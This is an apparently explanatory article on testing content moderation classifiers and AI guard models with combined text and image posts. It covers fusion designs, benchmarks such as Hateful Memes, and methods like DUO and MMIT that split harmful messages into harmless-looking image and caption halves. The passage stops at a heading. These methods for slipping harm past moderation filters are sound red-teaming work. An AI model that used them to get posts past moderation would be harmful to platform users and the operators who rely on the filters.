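# Testing content moderation classifiers with combined text and image inputs

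## How moderation systems judge text and images together

Content moderation means finding posts that break an online platform's rules and removing, hiding or labelling them. Large platforms receive more posts than people could inspect, so software does much of the sorting. A moderation classifier is a model or service that labels a post as harmful or acceptable under the platform's written rules, called its content policy. These policies can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 in Meta's.

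Many classifiers return a score for each type of harm, often between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the platform blocks the post. *Moderation*, OpenAI's documentation for its classifier, gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence and almost nothing for hate. Commercial systems also tend to combine trained models with fixed rules. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes Baidu's system as a deep neural network used alongside a huge list of banned words.

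A modality is one channel of a post, such as text, image or sound. Classifiers for a single modality are older and more familiar, and they work well enough when all the harmful content is in one channel. But some posts are harmful only when a reader considers the text and image together.

### Four designs

The simplest way to handle a captioned picture is to run a text classifier on the words and an image classifier on the picture, then combine the results. Engineers call this decision-level fusion. Its main advantage, as Wang and colleagues point out, is that engineers can use the method best suited to each modality.

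Suppose a system scores a post's text and image separately and compares the higher score with a threshold of 0.5. If the text and image each score 0.1, the post passes, even if the two are harmful together, because neither score reflects their combined meaning. Averaging the scores also gives 0.1. Lowering the threshold below 0.1 would catch this post, but also every harmless post with the same scores. Any rule that uses only the two scores has this limitation, because it gives the same verdict to any two posts with the same scores.

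Feature-level fusion combines text and image before classification. One network turns the text into a list of numbers, called features, another does the same for the image, and a single classifier makes the decision from both lists. Such a system can in principle learn that certain words are harmful next to certain pictures. A basic version places the two lists end to end. More elaborate versions pass words and image regions through the same network layers, so the picture can change how the network represents a word.

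A third design uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text inside an image. The system extracts the caption from a meme and passes it to a text classifier. This suits screenshots and slogans, where the harmful content is entirely in the words, but the system does not analyze the picture itself.

The newest design uses a guard model, a language or vision-language model trained to label content as safe or unsafe. A vision-language model takes text and images in one sequence, and the operator can supply the policy in the same sequence, in ordinary prose. *Shieldstral* (2026), a technical report on a model from the French company Mistral, shows how such a model yields a score. The operator writes a yes/no question, for instance whether the content promotes violence. The model computes a raw value for each possible next word, and the system keeps only the values for "yes"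 and "no":

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

With the cut at 0.5, the post counts as a violation when "yes" comes out ahead of "no".

### Why a pair can mean more than its parts

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard illustration. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment on its own, and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but the sentence printed over the photograph is an insult. If roses replace the skunk, the sentence is a compliment again. Nothing about a skunk should make an image classifier score it above a rose, so a system that scores text and image separately will treat both posts alike. OCR doesn't help, since it extracts the same sentence from each.

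In *ShieldVLM*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sort posts whose harm comes from combining text and image into five kinds. In semantic drift, the picture changes what a word refers to, so "odd clothing" becomes offensive beside a photograph of ethnic dress. In contextualization, the words keep their meaning but the setting makes the behaviour wrong, as with jokes at a mourning ceremony. Metaphor covers pictures that stand for something else, such as clowns used to express contempt. Implication covers threats that a reader infers, as when a phrase about following someone appears with a shadowy figure. The fifth kind depends on background knowledge, such as knowing that bringing chrysanthemums to a wedding is deeply offensive in cultures that associate the flower with mourning. Joining the modalities early is not enough to catch this kind, because a network can correctly combine the flower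 and the wedding and still pass the post if nothing in its training linked chrysanthemums to funerals.

### The Hateful Memes dataset

Kiela and colleagues, then at Facebook AI, built their dataset so that a classifier could not do well using only the text or only the image. They started from more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States and narrowed these to about 46,000 candidate memes. In the process, they discarded memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful without any picture. Annotators then rebuilt memes with licensed stock photographs that preserved the original meaning, and other annotators rated how hateful the results were.

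For each hateful meme, the annotators next looked for the smallest replacement of the image or text that would make it acceptable. The result is a harmless counterpart, an input that resembles a harmful one but is acceptable because its text or image has changed. Kiela and colleagues call these "benign confounders". The meme with the roses is the harmless counterpart of the one with the skunk. Both use the same sentence, so a text-only classifier must give them the same label and get one wrong. Image-only classifiers have the same problem with counterparts that keep the picture and change the text.

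The finished dataset contains 10,000 memes, 10% of them reserved for testing. Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing would score about 50%. Most of these are hateful only when the text and image are combined. Another 40% of the test memes are harmless counterparts to hateful ones.

| What the classifier used | Model | Test accuracy |
|--|--|--|
| Text and image | Human annotators | 84.70% |
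| Image only | Image-Grid (features of the whole picture) | 52.73% |
| Image only | Image-Region (features of detected objects) | 52.36% |
| Text only | BERT, a language model | 62.80% |
| Separate scores, averaged | BERT and an image network | 63.20% |
| Features placed end to end | BERT and an image network | 61.53% |
| Words and image regions in one network | Visual BERT, pretrained on image-text pairs | 69.47% |

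Image-only models barely beat a coin toss. Averaging the separate scores added 0.4 points to the text-only result, less than the variation between training runs, and placing the features end to end added nothing. The best joint model gained almost seven points over text alone and still finished 15 points behind people. All the models received the caption as typed text, so OCR mistakes play no part in these figures. (A different figure for the best 2020 baseline, 64.73%, also circulates. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), the account of an entry that took third place in the competition built on the dataset, quotes it.)

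Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Multimodal Content Moderation from an Asymmetric Angle with Mixed-modality*, later tested the higher-score rule directly. Their joint model reached 76.95% accuracy on Hateful Memes. When they fed the same model the text and the image separately and kept the higher probability, accuracy fell to 64.5%. They used a second test set from the competition, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. The gap may slightly overstate the joint model's advantage, since the separate scores came from a network tuned on pairs and not from dedicated single-modality classifiers. On a collection of Twitter posts, where the text carried most of the signal, accuracy hardly differed. The joint model reached 68.57%, the higher-score rule 67.7% and text alone 68.3%. How much a joint design gains depends on how many posts need one, and Hateful Memes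 was built to contain far more of them than ordinary traffic is likely to.

The 2020 baselines are outdated, but researchers continue to use the method of changing one part of a meme and holding the other fixed. For *SAFE-MEME* (2024), Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty built a set of 1,238 memes in which each picture appears with three texts, one explicitly hateful, one implicitly hateful and one harmless. Vision-language models used without special training still have difficulty judging text and images together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested several small, now older models on hateful memes. The best, GPT-4o-mini, had F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.62 on the hateful class under two kinds of prompt. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful posts that the system catches). Another model, Qwen2-7B, described one meme's contents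 perfectly but missed the cruel irony that made it hateful.

### Current services and open models

OpenAI's moderation service accepts text, an image or both. The current model is built on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. Of the 13 categories that OpenAI lists, only six apply to images: sexual content, two kinds of violence and three kinds of self-harm. OpenAI marks the other seven, which cover hate, harassment, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors, as "Text only", and an image sent alone scores 0 on all of them. The documented coverage therefore excludes a hateful meme whose harm depends on the picture, even if the user submits the picture and caption together.

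Microsoft's documentation describes broader coverage. *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists one service for text and another for single images, and each scores sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. A third service takes an image with up to 1,000 characters of attached text and scores the pair on the same four harms. It can also run OCR on the image and include up to 1,000 characters of the text it finds. Microsoft released this service as a preview in September 2024, and its overview still listed it as a preview in December 2025. It is hard to tell how deeply the service connects the text and image. Microsoft writes that analyzing them together can preserve context, but also that a result appears if "any content type" triggers a filter, which would describe the higher-score rule equally well.

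Other commercial products handle only text or only images. Cui and colleagues list Amazon Rekognition as an image service, and Mistral Moderation 2 classifies only text. In a pilot test, Cui and colleagues found that existing moderation services and models, including some that accept text and images together, were much less accurate on harm that arises only from the combination than on explicit harm.

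On Bluesky, an outside service called Hive automatically labels sexual content, graphic images and self-harm, while human moderators label rudeness, intolerance and threats. Majumdar and colleagues hand-labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts and found that the platform's system had caught 12% of the harmful ones, for an F1 of 0.22. Google's Gemini 3.5, a general vision-language model, caught 67% and reached an F1 of 0.60 when they gave it the full policy. A model from Meta's Llama Guard family, trained specifically as a safety classifier, scored 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built on. Only about 27 of the posts (2.7%) were harmful, so classifying a few posts differently would change these scores. The researchers also did not separate posts that are harmful only when the text and image are combined from posts where either one is plainly harmful by itself.

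Llama Guard may have performed poorly because developers build guard models mainly to screen what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer, rather than social media posts. Several recent guard models accept text-image pairs and are open, meaning that anyone can download and run them. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes Llama Guard 4 as a 12-billion-parameter classifier for text and for prompts that mix text with images. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator is a third of that size and takes text and, optionally, one image, the AI system's reply, or both. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and no hosted version, so operators must run it themselves.

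Moderation systems' published scores are limited evidence that they can judge the combined meaning of text and images. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.81 on two image-and-text benchmarks, VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench, against 0.68 for the best competing model. *SingGuard* (2026), a report on a guard model from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares these benchmarks and finds that neither includes cases where the image and text are each safe alone but unsafe together. When a vague question accompanies a picture of a dangerous object, both are needed to understand the request fully, but an image classifier could flag the picture alone.

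Shieldstral averages 83.8% F1 on multimodal safety tests, but its training recipe may not teach it to catch posts that are harmful only in combination. When a dataset includes images, the recipe labels a combined post unsafe if either the text or the image is unsafe. Read literally, that rule labels the skunk post safe because neither part is unsafe alone, so the training labels have the same flaw as the higher-score rule. The underlying model may still connect the picture and caption. Ant Group's developers addressed this more directly by training SingGuard partly on synthetic pairs that split a harmful intent between text and image.

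### Moderation classifiers as software under test

Documentation leaves an operator unsure whether a product connects a picture with its caption, so the practical answer is to test it. In software testing, a tester runs a program on an input for which the correct answer is already known, and any output that differs from that answer is an error. The source of the correct answer is called a test oracle. The correct answer is trivial to obtain for a program that adds numbers, but for a moderation classifier it depends on the policy and on what the post means. Under a policy against insults, the skunk post is harmful, so a system that scores it 0.1 and lets it through has made an error. Blocking the same sentence over roses would be the opposite error, a false alarm. DUO, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, generates harmful image-text pairs in bulk and reports an error each time one gets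 past the classifier.

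## Building test inputs from a text and an image

DUO builds each test post so that the correct answer is known in advance. It starts with a plainly harmful sentence, replaces part of it with a picture and leaves the rest as text. If the sentence is "group X are [insult]", the post might be a photograph of people from group X with "are [insult]" printed underneath. The picture and text together convey the original sentence, so a platform that bans the sentence should also block the post.

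The original sentence is called the seed sentence. The finished test post is called a fused input, and it combines material from two modalities so that the whole post has a known meaning.

More recent projects start with a harmful situation and look for a harmless text and a harmless picture that together suggest it. This takes more work, but it tests more directly whether a classifier can recognise harm that neither the text nor the picture contains on its own.

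### An idea from testing logic solvers

Wang and colleagues took the idea of fusion, and its name, from research on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which are programs that decide whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. A solver should return "satisfiable" for "x > 0 and x > 1", because x = 2 works, and "unsatisfiable" for "x > 0 and x < 0". Engineers use solvers to check other programs, so a wrong result can make a faulty program look correct. Test inputs for solvers, like those for moderation classifiers, are easy to generate, but it is hard to know the correct result for each one.

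Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, got around this by combining formulas whose answers they already knew. Their smallest example uses two satisfiable formulas:

x > 0 and x > 1

y < 0 and y < 1

Joining them with "and" gives a longer satisfiable formula, but not a demanding one, because the halves share no variables and the solver can handle each separately. To tie them together, the method introduces a new variable, z = x + y. It follows that x = z − y and y = z − x, so the tester can replace some of the x's and y's with these expressions:

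(x > 0 and z − y > 1) and (z − x < 0 and y < 1)

The fused formula must still be satisfiable. Take any solution of the first formula, say x = 2, and any solution of the second, say y = −1, and set z to their sum, 1. Then z − y is 2, z − x is −1, and all four conditions hold. The same reasoning works for any two satisfiable formulas, so a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" has a bug. If both formulas are unsatisfiable, the tester joins them with "or" and adds z = x + y as a condition. Without that condition, some values of z might make the fused formula true.

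Software testers call a rule like this a metamorphic relation, meaning that it specifies how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. In four months, Winterer and colleagues' tool, YinYang, found 45 confirmed bugs in two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, and 29 of them made a solver give a wrong answer. To check whether the shared variable mattered, the researchers took the original formulas behind 50 reported bugs and joined them without it. Only 5 of the bugs reappeared. The moderation equivalent of joining formulas without a shared variable would be putting a harmful picture beside an unrelated harmful sentence, which a classifier could block without connecting the two.

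Fusion also works when the tester has only one system to test. A tester with several solvers can compare their answers and look for disagreements, and yinyang's documentation, *Fusion*, recommends a different technique for that case. But comparing answers doesn't reveal a mistake that every system makes. Winterer and colleagues found one fused formula that both Z3 and CVC4 got wrong in the same way. Moderation services could also agree on a wrong answer. For example, two services that score text and image separately would both pass the skunk meme.

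DUO follows YinYang more loosely than the shared name suggests. YinYang fuses two complete tests, each with a known answer, whereas DUO fuses two unlabeled keywords and takes the label from the sentence they would form together. DUO also has no equivalent of YinYang's proof. A photograph and a caption convey the seed sentence only if people read them that way, and much of DUO's procedure is meant to make that reading likely.

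### From datasets to seed sentences

DUO covers three kinds of harm, with one sentence template for each.

| Harm | Template | Slot A | Slot B |
|--|--|--|--|
| Hate and abuse | A is/are B | A group | A negative noun or adjective |
| Malicious advertising | A: B | A product | Contact details |
| Pornography | A your/my B | A verb | A sexual body part |

DUO takes the words for the slots from six existing datasets, one for each kind of harm in English and in Chinese. The English hate dataset has about 150,000 annotations of social media posts, and the English pornography dataset has 537 sexual text messages. The English advertising dataset has 5,574 phone messages, some spam and some legitimate, from a British web forum. The Chinese pornography dataset has 62,876 paragraphs from online novels, 7,360 of them pornographic.

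Most words in these datasets are ordinary, so DUO needs a way to pick out the distinctive ones. It uses TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which gives a word a high score if it occurs often in one document but in few documents overall. In its basic form, the score of a word w in a document d is:

TF-IDF(w, d) = tf(w, d) × log(N / df(w))

Here tf(w, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(w) is the number that contain the word. Suppose a collection has 1,000 messages, and one of them uses "tobacco" and "today" twice each. If "tobacco" occurs in 10 messages, its score is 2 × log(100), or about 9.2 with natural logarithms. If "today" occurs in 500 messages, its score is 2 × log(2), or about 1.4. DUO removes very common words such as "the" before scoring and keeps the 20 highest-scoring words from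 each dataset.

TF-IDF measures how distinctive a word is, not how harmful it is or which slot it fits. To determine the slot, DUO retrieves five sentences containing each keyword and runs two standard language tools on them. One labels the word's part of speech, and the other recognises names, including the names of groups. DUO then takes a vote across the five results, which helps with words that have several uses.

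For a hateful sentence, slot A takes a noun that names a group, and slot B takes another noun or an adjective that a sentiment tool rates as negative. For an advertisement, A is a noun and B starts with a contact label such as "Tel" or "Email". The pornography filter is the crudest because it accepts any verb for A and any noun for B, without checking at this stage that B is a body part. DUO later runs the seed sentences through a text classifier, which should remove many of the nonsensical ones.

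The result is 100 keyword pairs for each kind of harm in each language, or 600 in all. Their variety is limited because each dataset supplies only 20 keywords to fill the 200 slots in 100 pairs. On average, a keyword appears in about ten pairs. If some of the 20 fit neither slot, the others appear more often.

### From words to pictures

DUO turns a keyword into pictures by running a Google image search and taking the top five results. Baidu's image recognition service then identifies the main object in each picture, and DUO discards any picture whose main object doesn't match the keyword. One keyword can therefore yield several test images.

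This check removes irrelevant search results, but it favours words that name objects. An object recognition service can identify a pig, one of the insulting nouns that Wang and colleagues give as examples, but it can't identify "lazy". Adjectives are therefore more likely to stay in the text, with the group shown in the picture. Some group names may also fail the check, because the service might label a member of a religious or national group only as a person.

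The other keyword stays as text, along with the connecting word from the template. In a hateful pair where the picture shows the group, the text would be "are [insult]". DUO then has to print this text on the picture so that people can read it, see what the picture shows and take in the two parts in the right order.

### Placing the text

DUO first sets the size of the text. The recognition service returns a rectangle around the main object, and DUO gives the text an area between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of the rectangle. Wang and colleagues chose these limits by hand, from experience.

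DUO then considers nine positions for the text, combining top, middle and bottom with left, middle and right. It rejects any position where the text and the object overlap by more than 30%. It also follows reading order, from left to right and top to bottom. A comes before B in all three templates, so if the picture shows A, the text must go to the right of it or below it. That leaves middle right, bottom middle and bottom right.

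For example, in an image of 900 by 900 pixels, with coordinates measured from the top left corner, the main object might span (100, 100) to (700, 600). It is then 600 pixels wide and 500 high, with an area of 300,000 pixels. The text may cover between 240,000 and 360,000 pixels. In this example, the text block is also 600 by 500 pixels.

| Position | Area the text would occupy | Overlap in pixels | Overlap as a share | Result |
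|--|--|--|--|--|
| Middle right | (300, 200) to (900, 700) | 400 × 400 = 160,000 | 53% | Reject |
| Bottom middle | (150, 400) to (750, 900) | 550 × 200 = 110,000 | 37% | Reject |
| Bottom right | (300, 400) to (900, 900) | 400 × 200 = 80,000 | 27% | Accept |

Only bottom right passes, so the text goes there. DUO picks a position at random when several pass and discards the combination when none do. The shape of the text block also matters. A 600 by 400 pixel block, which has the smallest permitted area, would also fit at bottom middle, with about 23% of it covering the object.

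The same picture may be unusable if it shows B, because the text would then hold A and have to go above the object or to its left. With a 600 by 500 block, the overlap would be 67% at top left, 73% at top middle and 67% at middle left, so DUO would discard the combination. Large objects are a problem whether the picture shows A or B. If the object's rectangle fills more than two-thirds of the image, even the smallest permitted text must overlap it by more than 30%, which rules out many close-up portraits.

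Finally, DUO draws an outline around each letter in a contrasting colour, so that the text stays legible on any background.

### Video and sound

The same keyword pairs can produce videos that combine any two of pictures, text and speech, or all three. DUO generates the speech with a text-to-speech service. The parts are arranged in time instead of by position on the page, so the video presents A before B. If A is spoken and B is a picture, the screen stays blank until the speech ends. When a video uses all three modalities, the connecting word appears as text between the other two parts.

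Researchers have extended the approach to other kinds of input. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) covers audio alone and warns that an input may stop being harmful after many modifications. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) covers sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful when seen together.

### Splitting a harmful scenario into harmless halves

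DUO's text often contains the insult itself, so a classifier that can read it may not need the image. Testing whether a classifier combines text and image requires posts in which each is harmless on its own. For *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for such posts in SPA-VL, a dataset of roughly 80,000 samples for making vision-language models safer. They used one model to check the text and another to check the image. Once they required both to be harmless, only 40 pairs remained, or about one in 2,000.

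The rate of one in 2,000 may not apply to social media posts, because SPA-VL contains questions for AI systems and its creators were not looking for content that is harmful only in combination. But Cui and colleagues also found few suitable posts when they built MMIT (multimodal implicit toxicity), a dataset of 2,100 pairs. Half of the pairs are statements of the kind people post online, and only 33 of these 1,050 came from existing data. The other half are questions that someone might ask an AI system, and 593 of these came from existing safety tests.

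Cui and colleagues created the remaining statements in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, lists specific harmful behaviours and scenarios for each category of risk.
2. GPT-4o splits each scenario into a sentence and a description of a picture. Each has to be harmless by itself, and together they have to convey the original scenario. Another model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, generates the picture.
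3. GPT-4o checks the text and the picture separately and revises either one if it is unsafe. Once both pass, it checks whether the pair still conveys the scenario and, if not, revises both. The cycle repeats until the pair passes or reaches a fixed limit.
4. Human annotators review the pairs that passed and rewrite those that fall short.

The questions go through a similar process, starting from the text of the statements.

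In these checks, a harmless text contains no hate speech, discrimination, misinformation or inappropriate language, and nothing that could encourage violence, illegal acts or invasions of privacy. A harmless picture contains no hate symbols, pornography or other harmful imagery.

In the second step, GPT-4o receives examples of the five kinds of interaction described earlier (semantic drift, contextualization, metaphor, implication and background knowledge), which give it several ways to split a scenario. For example, the scenario of the guest who brings chrysanthemums to a wedding could be split into a sentence about choosing flowers for a friend's wedding and a picture of chrysanthemums. Neither is offensive by itself, but a reader who knows the custom would connect them. If the picture also showed a funeral, the meaning would be clearer, but the post would rely less on background knowledge.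 If it showed white flowers that readers couldn't identify, the meaning would be lost.

Making each half safer tends to make the combined meaning harder to see, so the third step has to balance the two. In that step, GPT-4o has access to the intended scenario when it judges whether a pair conveys it, so it may accept a connection that nobody else would notice. Human review helps, but the annotators were the researchers and their colleagues, who also knew what kind of harm to look for.

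*Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness more directly. Its pipeline uses several AI agents built on newer OpenAI models. One agent proposes an openly harmful scene. Another replaces the telltale objects with innocent ones, splits the result into a picture and a caption, and records its reasons. A panel of AI judges then examines the pair. Some judges see only the picture and caption, some also see the recorded reasons, and some know that the pair is harmful but have to work out why. A final agent approves the pair or sends it back with comments, and people check every approved pair.

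The resulting Covert Toxic Dataset has 2,122 image-text pairs. To confirm that the images and texts are harmless on their own, Wu and colleagues ran them through OpenAI's moderation service and got average scores of 0.0029 for the images and 0.000118 for the texts. The image score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the service always gives an image sent alone a 0 on its text-only categories, such as hate and illicit advice.

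One of Wu and colleagues' examples pairs a picture of white powder with contact details, which together hint at drug dealing. Their pipeline can replace drugs with flour to hide the harm, but a real flour seller could post much the same thing. The fainter the clues, the more the correct label depends on what a reader guesses about the person posting, and a classifier that blocks the post may also block honest sellers.

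Liu and colleagues used two methods to make up for the shortage they found. In the first, they kept harmless pictures from existing datasets and used a model to rewrite the openly harmful text beside them so that the harm depended on the picture. In the second, they used Google's Gemini to generate both text and pictures for everyday dangers, such as mixing household chemicals. The first method produced 591 samples and the second produced 496.

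For the first method, Liu and colleagues gave each candidate pair to one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and kept only the pairs that drew an unsafe or controversial answer. This produces harder tests, but that model, and probably similar ones, will fail more often on the selected pairs than on all the pairs generated.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in how much human work they need and in whether the text and the image must each be harmless on its own. The table adds a fifth project, VLSafetyBencher, from *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to run without human help.

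| Method | Starting material | Size | Human checking | Must each half be harmless? |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| DUO, Wang and colleagues | Keywords from six text datasets | 600 keyword pairs, several posts from each | A sample | No |
| MMIT, Cui and colleagues | Scenarios from GPT-4o, some existing data | 2,100 pairs | Every pair | Yes |
| Covert Toxic Dataset, Wu and colleagues | Scenes from AI agents | 2,122 pairs | Every pair | Yes |
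| CSR-Bench safety subset, Liu and colleagues | Existing data and scenarios from Gemini | 1,087 pairs | Every pair | Yes |
| VLSafetyBencher, Zhu and colleagues | About 300,000 images | 4,000 pairs | None during construction | Not always |

Generating test pairs has become cheap. For VLSafetyBencher, Zhu and colleagues built 4,000 pairs in about a week and paid $1.34 in fees for the model that ran the agents. That figure excludes the 16 data centre GPUs used in the experiments, which would total about 2,900 GPU-hours if all of them ran for the full 7.57 days. DUO is also cheap to run, since it relies on search, recognition and speech services and takes its labels from the seed sentences. For MMIT, the main expense is probably the annotators' time, because they checked all 2,100 pairs in several rounds.

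Full automation brings savings but leaves testers less certain about what each pair tests. Complementarity, one of VLSafetyBencher's three strategies, splits the information needed to recognise a risk between the picture and the text. But Zhu and colleagues also describe it as producing pairs with harm in both halves, so a tester cannot assume that either half would seem harmless on its own. When they checked 150 of their pairs by hand, 140 matched the intended strategy. That rate is good for a cheap process, but it would still leave hundreds of mismatches in a set of 4,000.

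DUO's clearest weakness is its lack of variety. All its hateful posts in a given language are built from one sentence pattern and a small set of words. Wang and colleagues did not try more complicated templates because the simple ones already exposed many errors, though they list more templates and keywords as future work. A classifier could learn to catch "group X are [insult]" and still miss a threat, a sarcastic compliment or a joke about a funeral. MMIT covers 31 subcategories, including health misinformation and breaches of professional ethics, but its pairs are spread unevenly among them. Only 51 of the 2,100 pairs fall under hate speech and insults. A team mainly concerned with insults might get more from DUO, which has 200 keyword pairs for hate and abuse and works in two languages.

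Realism is harder to compare. DUO uses pictures from the web, and crowd workers rated its posts at about 4 out of 5 for realism. But its text can be as large as the main object, unlike the narrow caption of a typical meme, and its keywords come from text messages and novels as well as social media. Wang and colleagues suggest using image and video generators to make the posts more lifelike. The newer projects use image generators, and their sentences read more like something a person would write. But their scenarios mostly come from language models and may differ from the harmful posts people actually make.

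Whether each half is harmless alone affects how to interpret a result. A classifier that passes a DUO post saying "are [insult]" over a picture of group X has made an error, but blocking the post is little evidence that it connected the text and picture, because a list of banned words could have caught the insult. In other DUO pairs, a picture of cigarettes and a phone number may both be harmless alone, while the picture in a pornographic pair may be explicit by itself. Blocking an MMIT pair is better evidence that the classifier combined the two halves, though it could still have reacted to one of them for a poor reason.

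A tester can check this by submitting the text alone, the image alone and the complete post. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) builds similar controls into its tests of general vision-language models. Each test starts with an image and a question that the model answers correctly, and has four versions: the original, one with only the image edited, one with only the question edited, and one with both edited. A failure counts as a joint failure only if the model gets the first three right and the fourth wrong.

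Duan and colleagues want all four versions to have the same correct answer, but a moderation test needs different answers when a post's text and picture are harmful only together. The classifier should pass the text alone and the picture alone, and block the combination. The controls also have to match the complete post in every other respect. Duan and colleagues' image editor slightly alters any picture it processes, so they run even the pictures they don't want to change through it. A tester using DUO would similarly want to keep the text in the same font, size and position when removing the picture behind it.

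Duan and colleagues' results also show why a tester cannot work out the label of a combined post from its parts. Two edits that each preserve the correct answer can change it when combined. Suppose a photograph shows two red cups and the question is how many red cups there are. Making one cup slightly orange may leave the answer at two, and so may changing "red" to "bright red" in the question, but with both changes the answer could be one. Duan and colleagues checked the apparent joint failures in their tests and rejected 22.5% of them. Most of the rejected cases failed the check on the combined input, which can happen because the correct answer has changed, the input no longer makes sense or the model's answer was acceptable.

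## Establishing the correct answer for each test input

A computer can quickly generate a thousand fused inputs, but people would have to look at each one to label it correctly. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. For many programs, the correct output is unknown, ambiguous or too much work to determine. Moderation classifiers are a hard case because even people who have read the same policy disagree about some posts.

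Metamorphic testing is a common way to test a program when the correct answer is hard to establish. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily tell whether the program's answer is the shortest route, but a tester can run the program again from the destination back to the start. If every link works in both directions, the two distances must match. If the route from c to a passes through b, the distances from c to b and from b to a must also add up to the total. The paper shows that checks like these expose a bug in a sample program without anyone working out the true shortest route.

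Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as an implication. For two inputs it is:

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the program under test. R_i, the input relation, describes how the second input differs from the first, and R_o, the output relation, describes what must then be true of the two outputs. In the route example, R_i means the start and destination are swapped, and R_o means the distances are equal. The tester reports a fault when R_i is true and R_o is false.

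This works only if the rule holds for every correct program. The rule about distances in a two-way network always does, but rules about language rarely hold so strictly. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, surveyed 93 studies and listed the validity of these relations among the field's open problems. A small change in wording can change the right answer, so even a sentence and its paraphrase may not always require the same output. A relation can produce false alarms if it is too strong, or miss real failures if it is too weak.

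Even a valid relation can't reveal an error that a program makes on both inputs. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using questions with known correct answers. In about 27% of the tests, the outputs satisfied the relation although the model's first answer was wrong. A moderation service that passes both a harmful sentence and its fused version would also look consistent.

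### DUO's relation and its assumption

DUO's relation is that a harmful sentence stays harmful when one of its words becomes a picture. Call the seed sentence s and the fused input x. T(s) is the verdict of the vendor's text service on the sentence, and M(x) is the verdict of its image or video service on the post. Then:

x is a fused version of s, and T(s) = harmful ⇒ M(x) = harmful

DUO reports an error when T(s) is "harmful" and M(x) is "acceptable". It builds tests only from sentences that the text service labels harmful, which avoids the problem of consistent mistakes.

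The relation compares the outputs of two different programs, whereas the definition Cho and colleagues use compares outputs of the same program, f. A violation therefore shows that a vendor's text and image services classify what should be the same message differently. This is an error only if both services are meant to enforce the same rule.

DUO also tests only whether a service blocks harmful posts, so a service that blocked every picture would pass. A tester therefore needs harmless posts as well, and a template can supply those too. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes training sentences of the form "[subject] is selfish", which are hateful when the subject is a demographic group and harmless when it is an object such as a blanket. A tester could do the same with fused inputs by keeping the caption and replacing the photograph of group X with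 one of a blanket.

DUO assumes that h(x) = h(s), where h is the correct label under the policy. This is true only if readers can recover the seed sentence from the picture and text, and if the harm depends on what the post means rather than on how it looks. The first condition fails if readers see only "some people" in a photograph of group X, because the post then no longer insults the group. The second can fail if readers understand the insult but the picture turns it into a mild joke, because the post may then no longer be harmful.

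### The seed filter

Before generating posts for a vendor, DUO sends the seed sentences to that vendor's text service and drops those the service doesn't flag. Wang and colleagues started with 100 sentences for each vendor and kind of harm. The table shows how many they kept.

| Vendor | Abuse and hate | Pornography | Malicious advertising |
|--|--|--|--|
| Google | 81 | 74 | No figure |
| Baidu | 89 | 95 | 91 |
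| Tencent | 84 | 89 | 91 |
| Alibaba | 74 | 85 | 84 |

The filter kept 937 of the 1,100 sentences (85%). It removes the nonsensical sentences that DUO's templates sometimes produce and sentences that the vendor considers acceptable. It also removes insults that the text service doesn't recognise. When a fused version of a remaining sentence gets past moderation, the vendor can't easily reply that its policy allows the statement, because its own text service flagged it.

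But the filter reflects only the vendor's own judgment. If a text service wrongly flags an honest shop's telephone number as a malicious advertisement, the sentence stays in the test set, and DUO counts an error when the image service correctly passes the fused version. The filter also excludes the text service's real misses from the results. Some of the 26 abuse sentences that Alibaba's text service passed may have been harmless, but others may have been insults that it missed. Because each vendor has its own filtered set, two vendors' results come from partly different tests.

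It is unclear how the filter applied to the two research models, ResNet and Vision Transformer. Wang and colleagues write that they entered the seed sentences into every product and model and kept those recognised as harmful. But both research models are image classifiers and cannot take a sentence as text, and the paper's table of surviving seeds has no row for either of them, or for Amazon. The researchers may have turned the sentences into pictures of text, used the results of a commercial text service or skipped the filter. If a model failed to flag a picture of the whole sentence, its failure on the fused version would be weak evidence about combining text and images. If a commercial service did the filtering, the model might never have learned the insult in any form.

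### What people made of the posts

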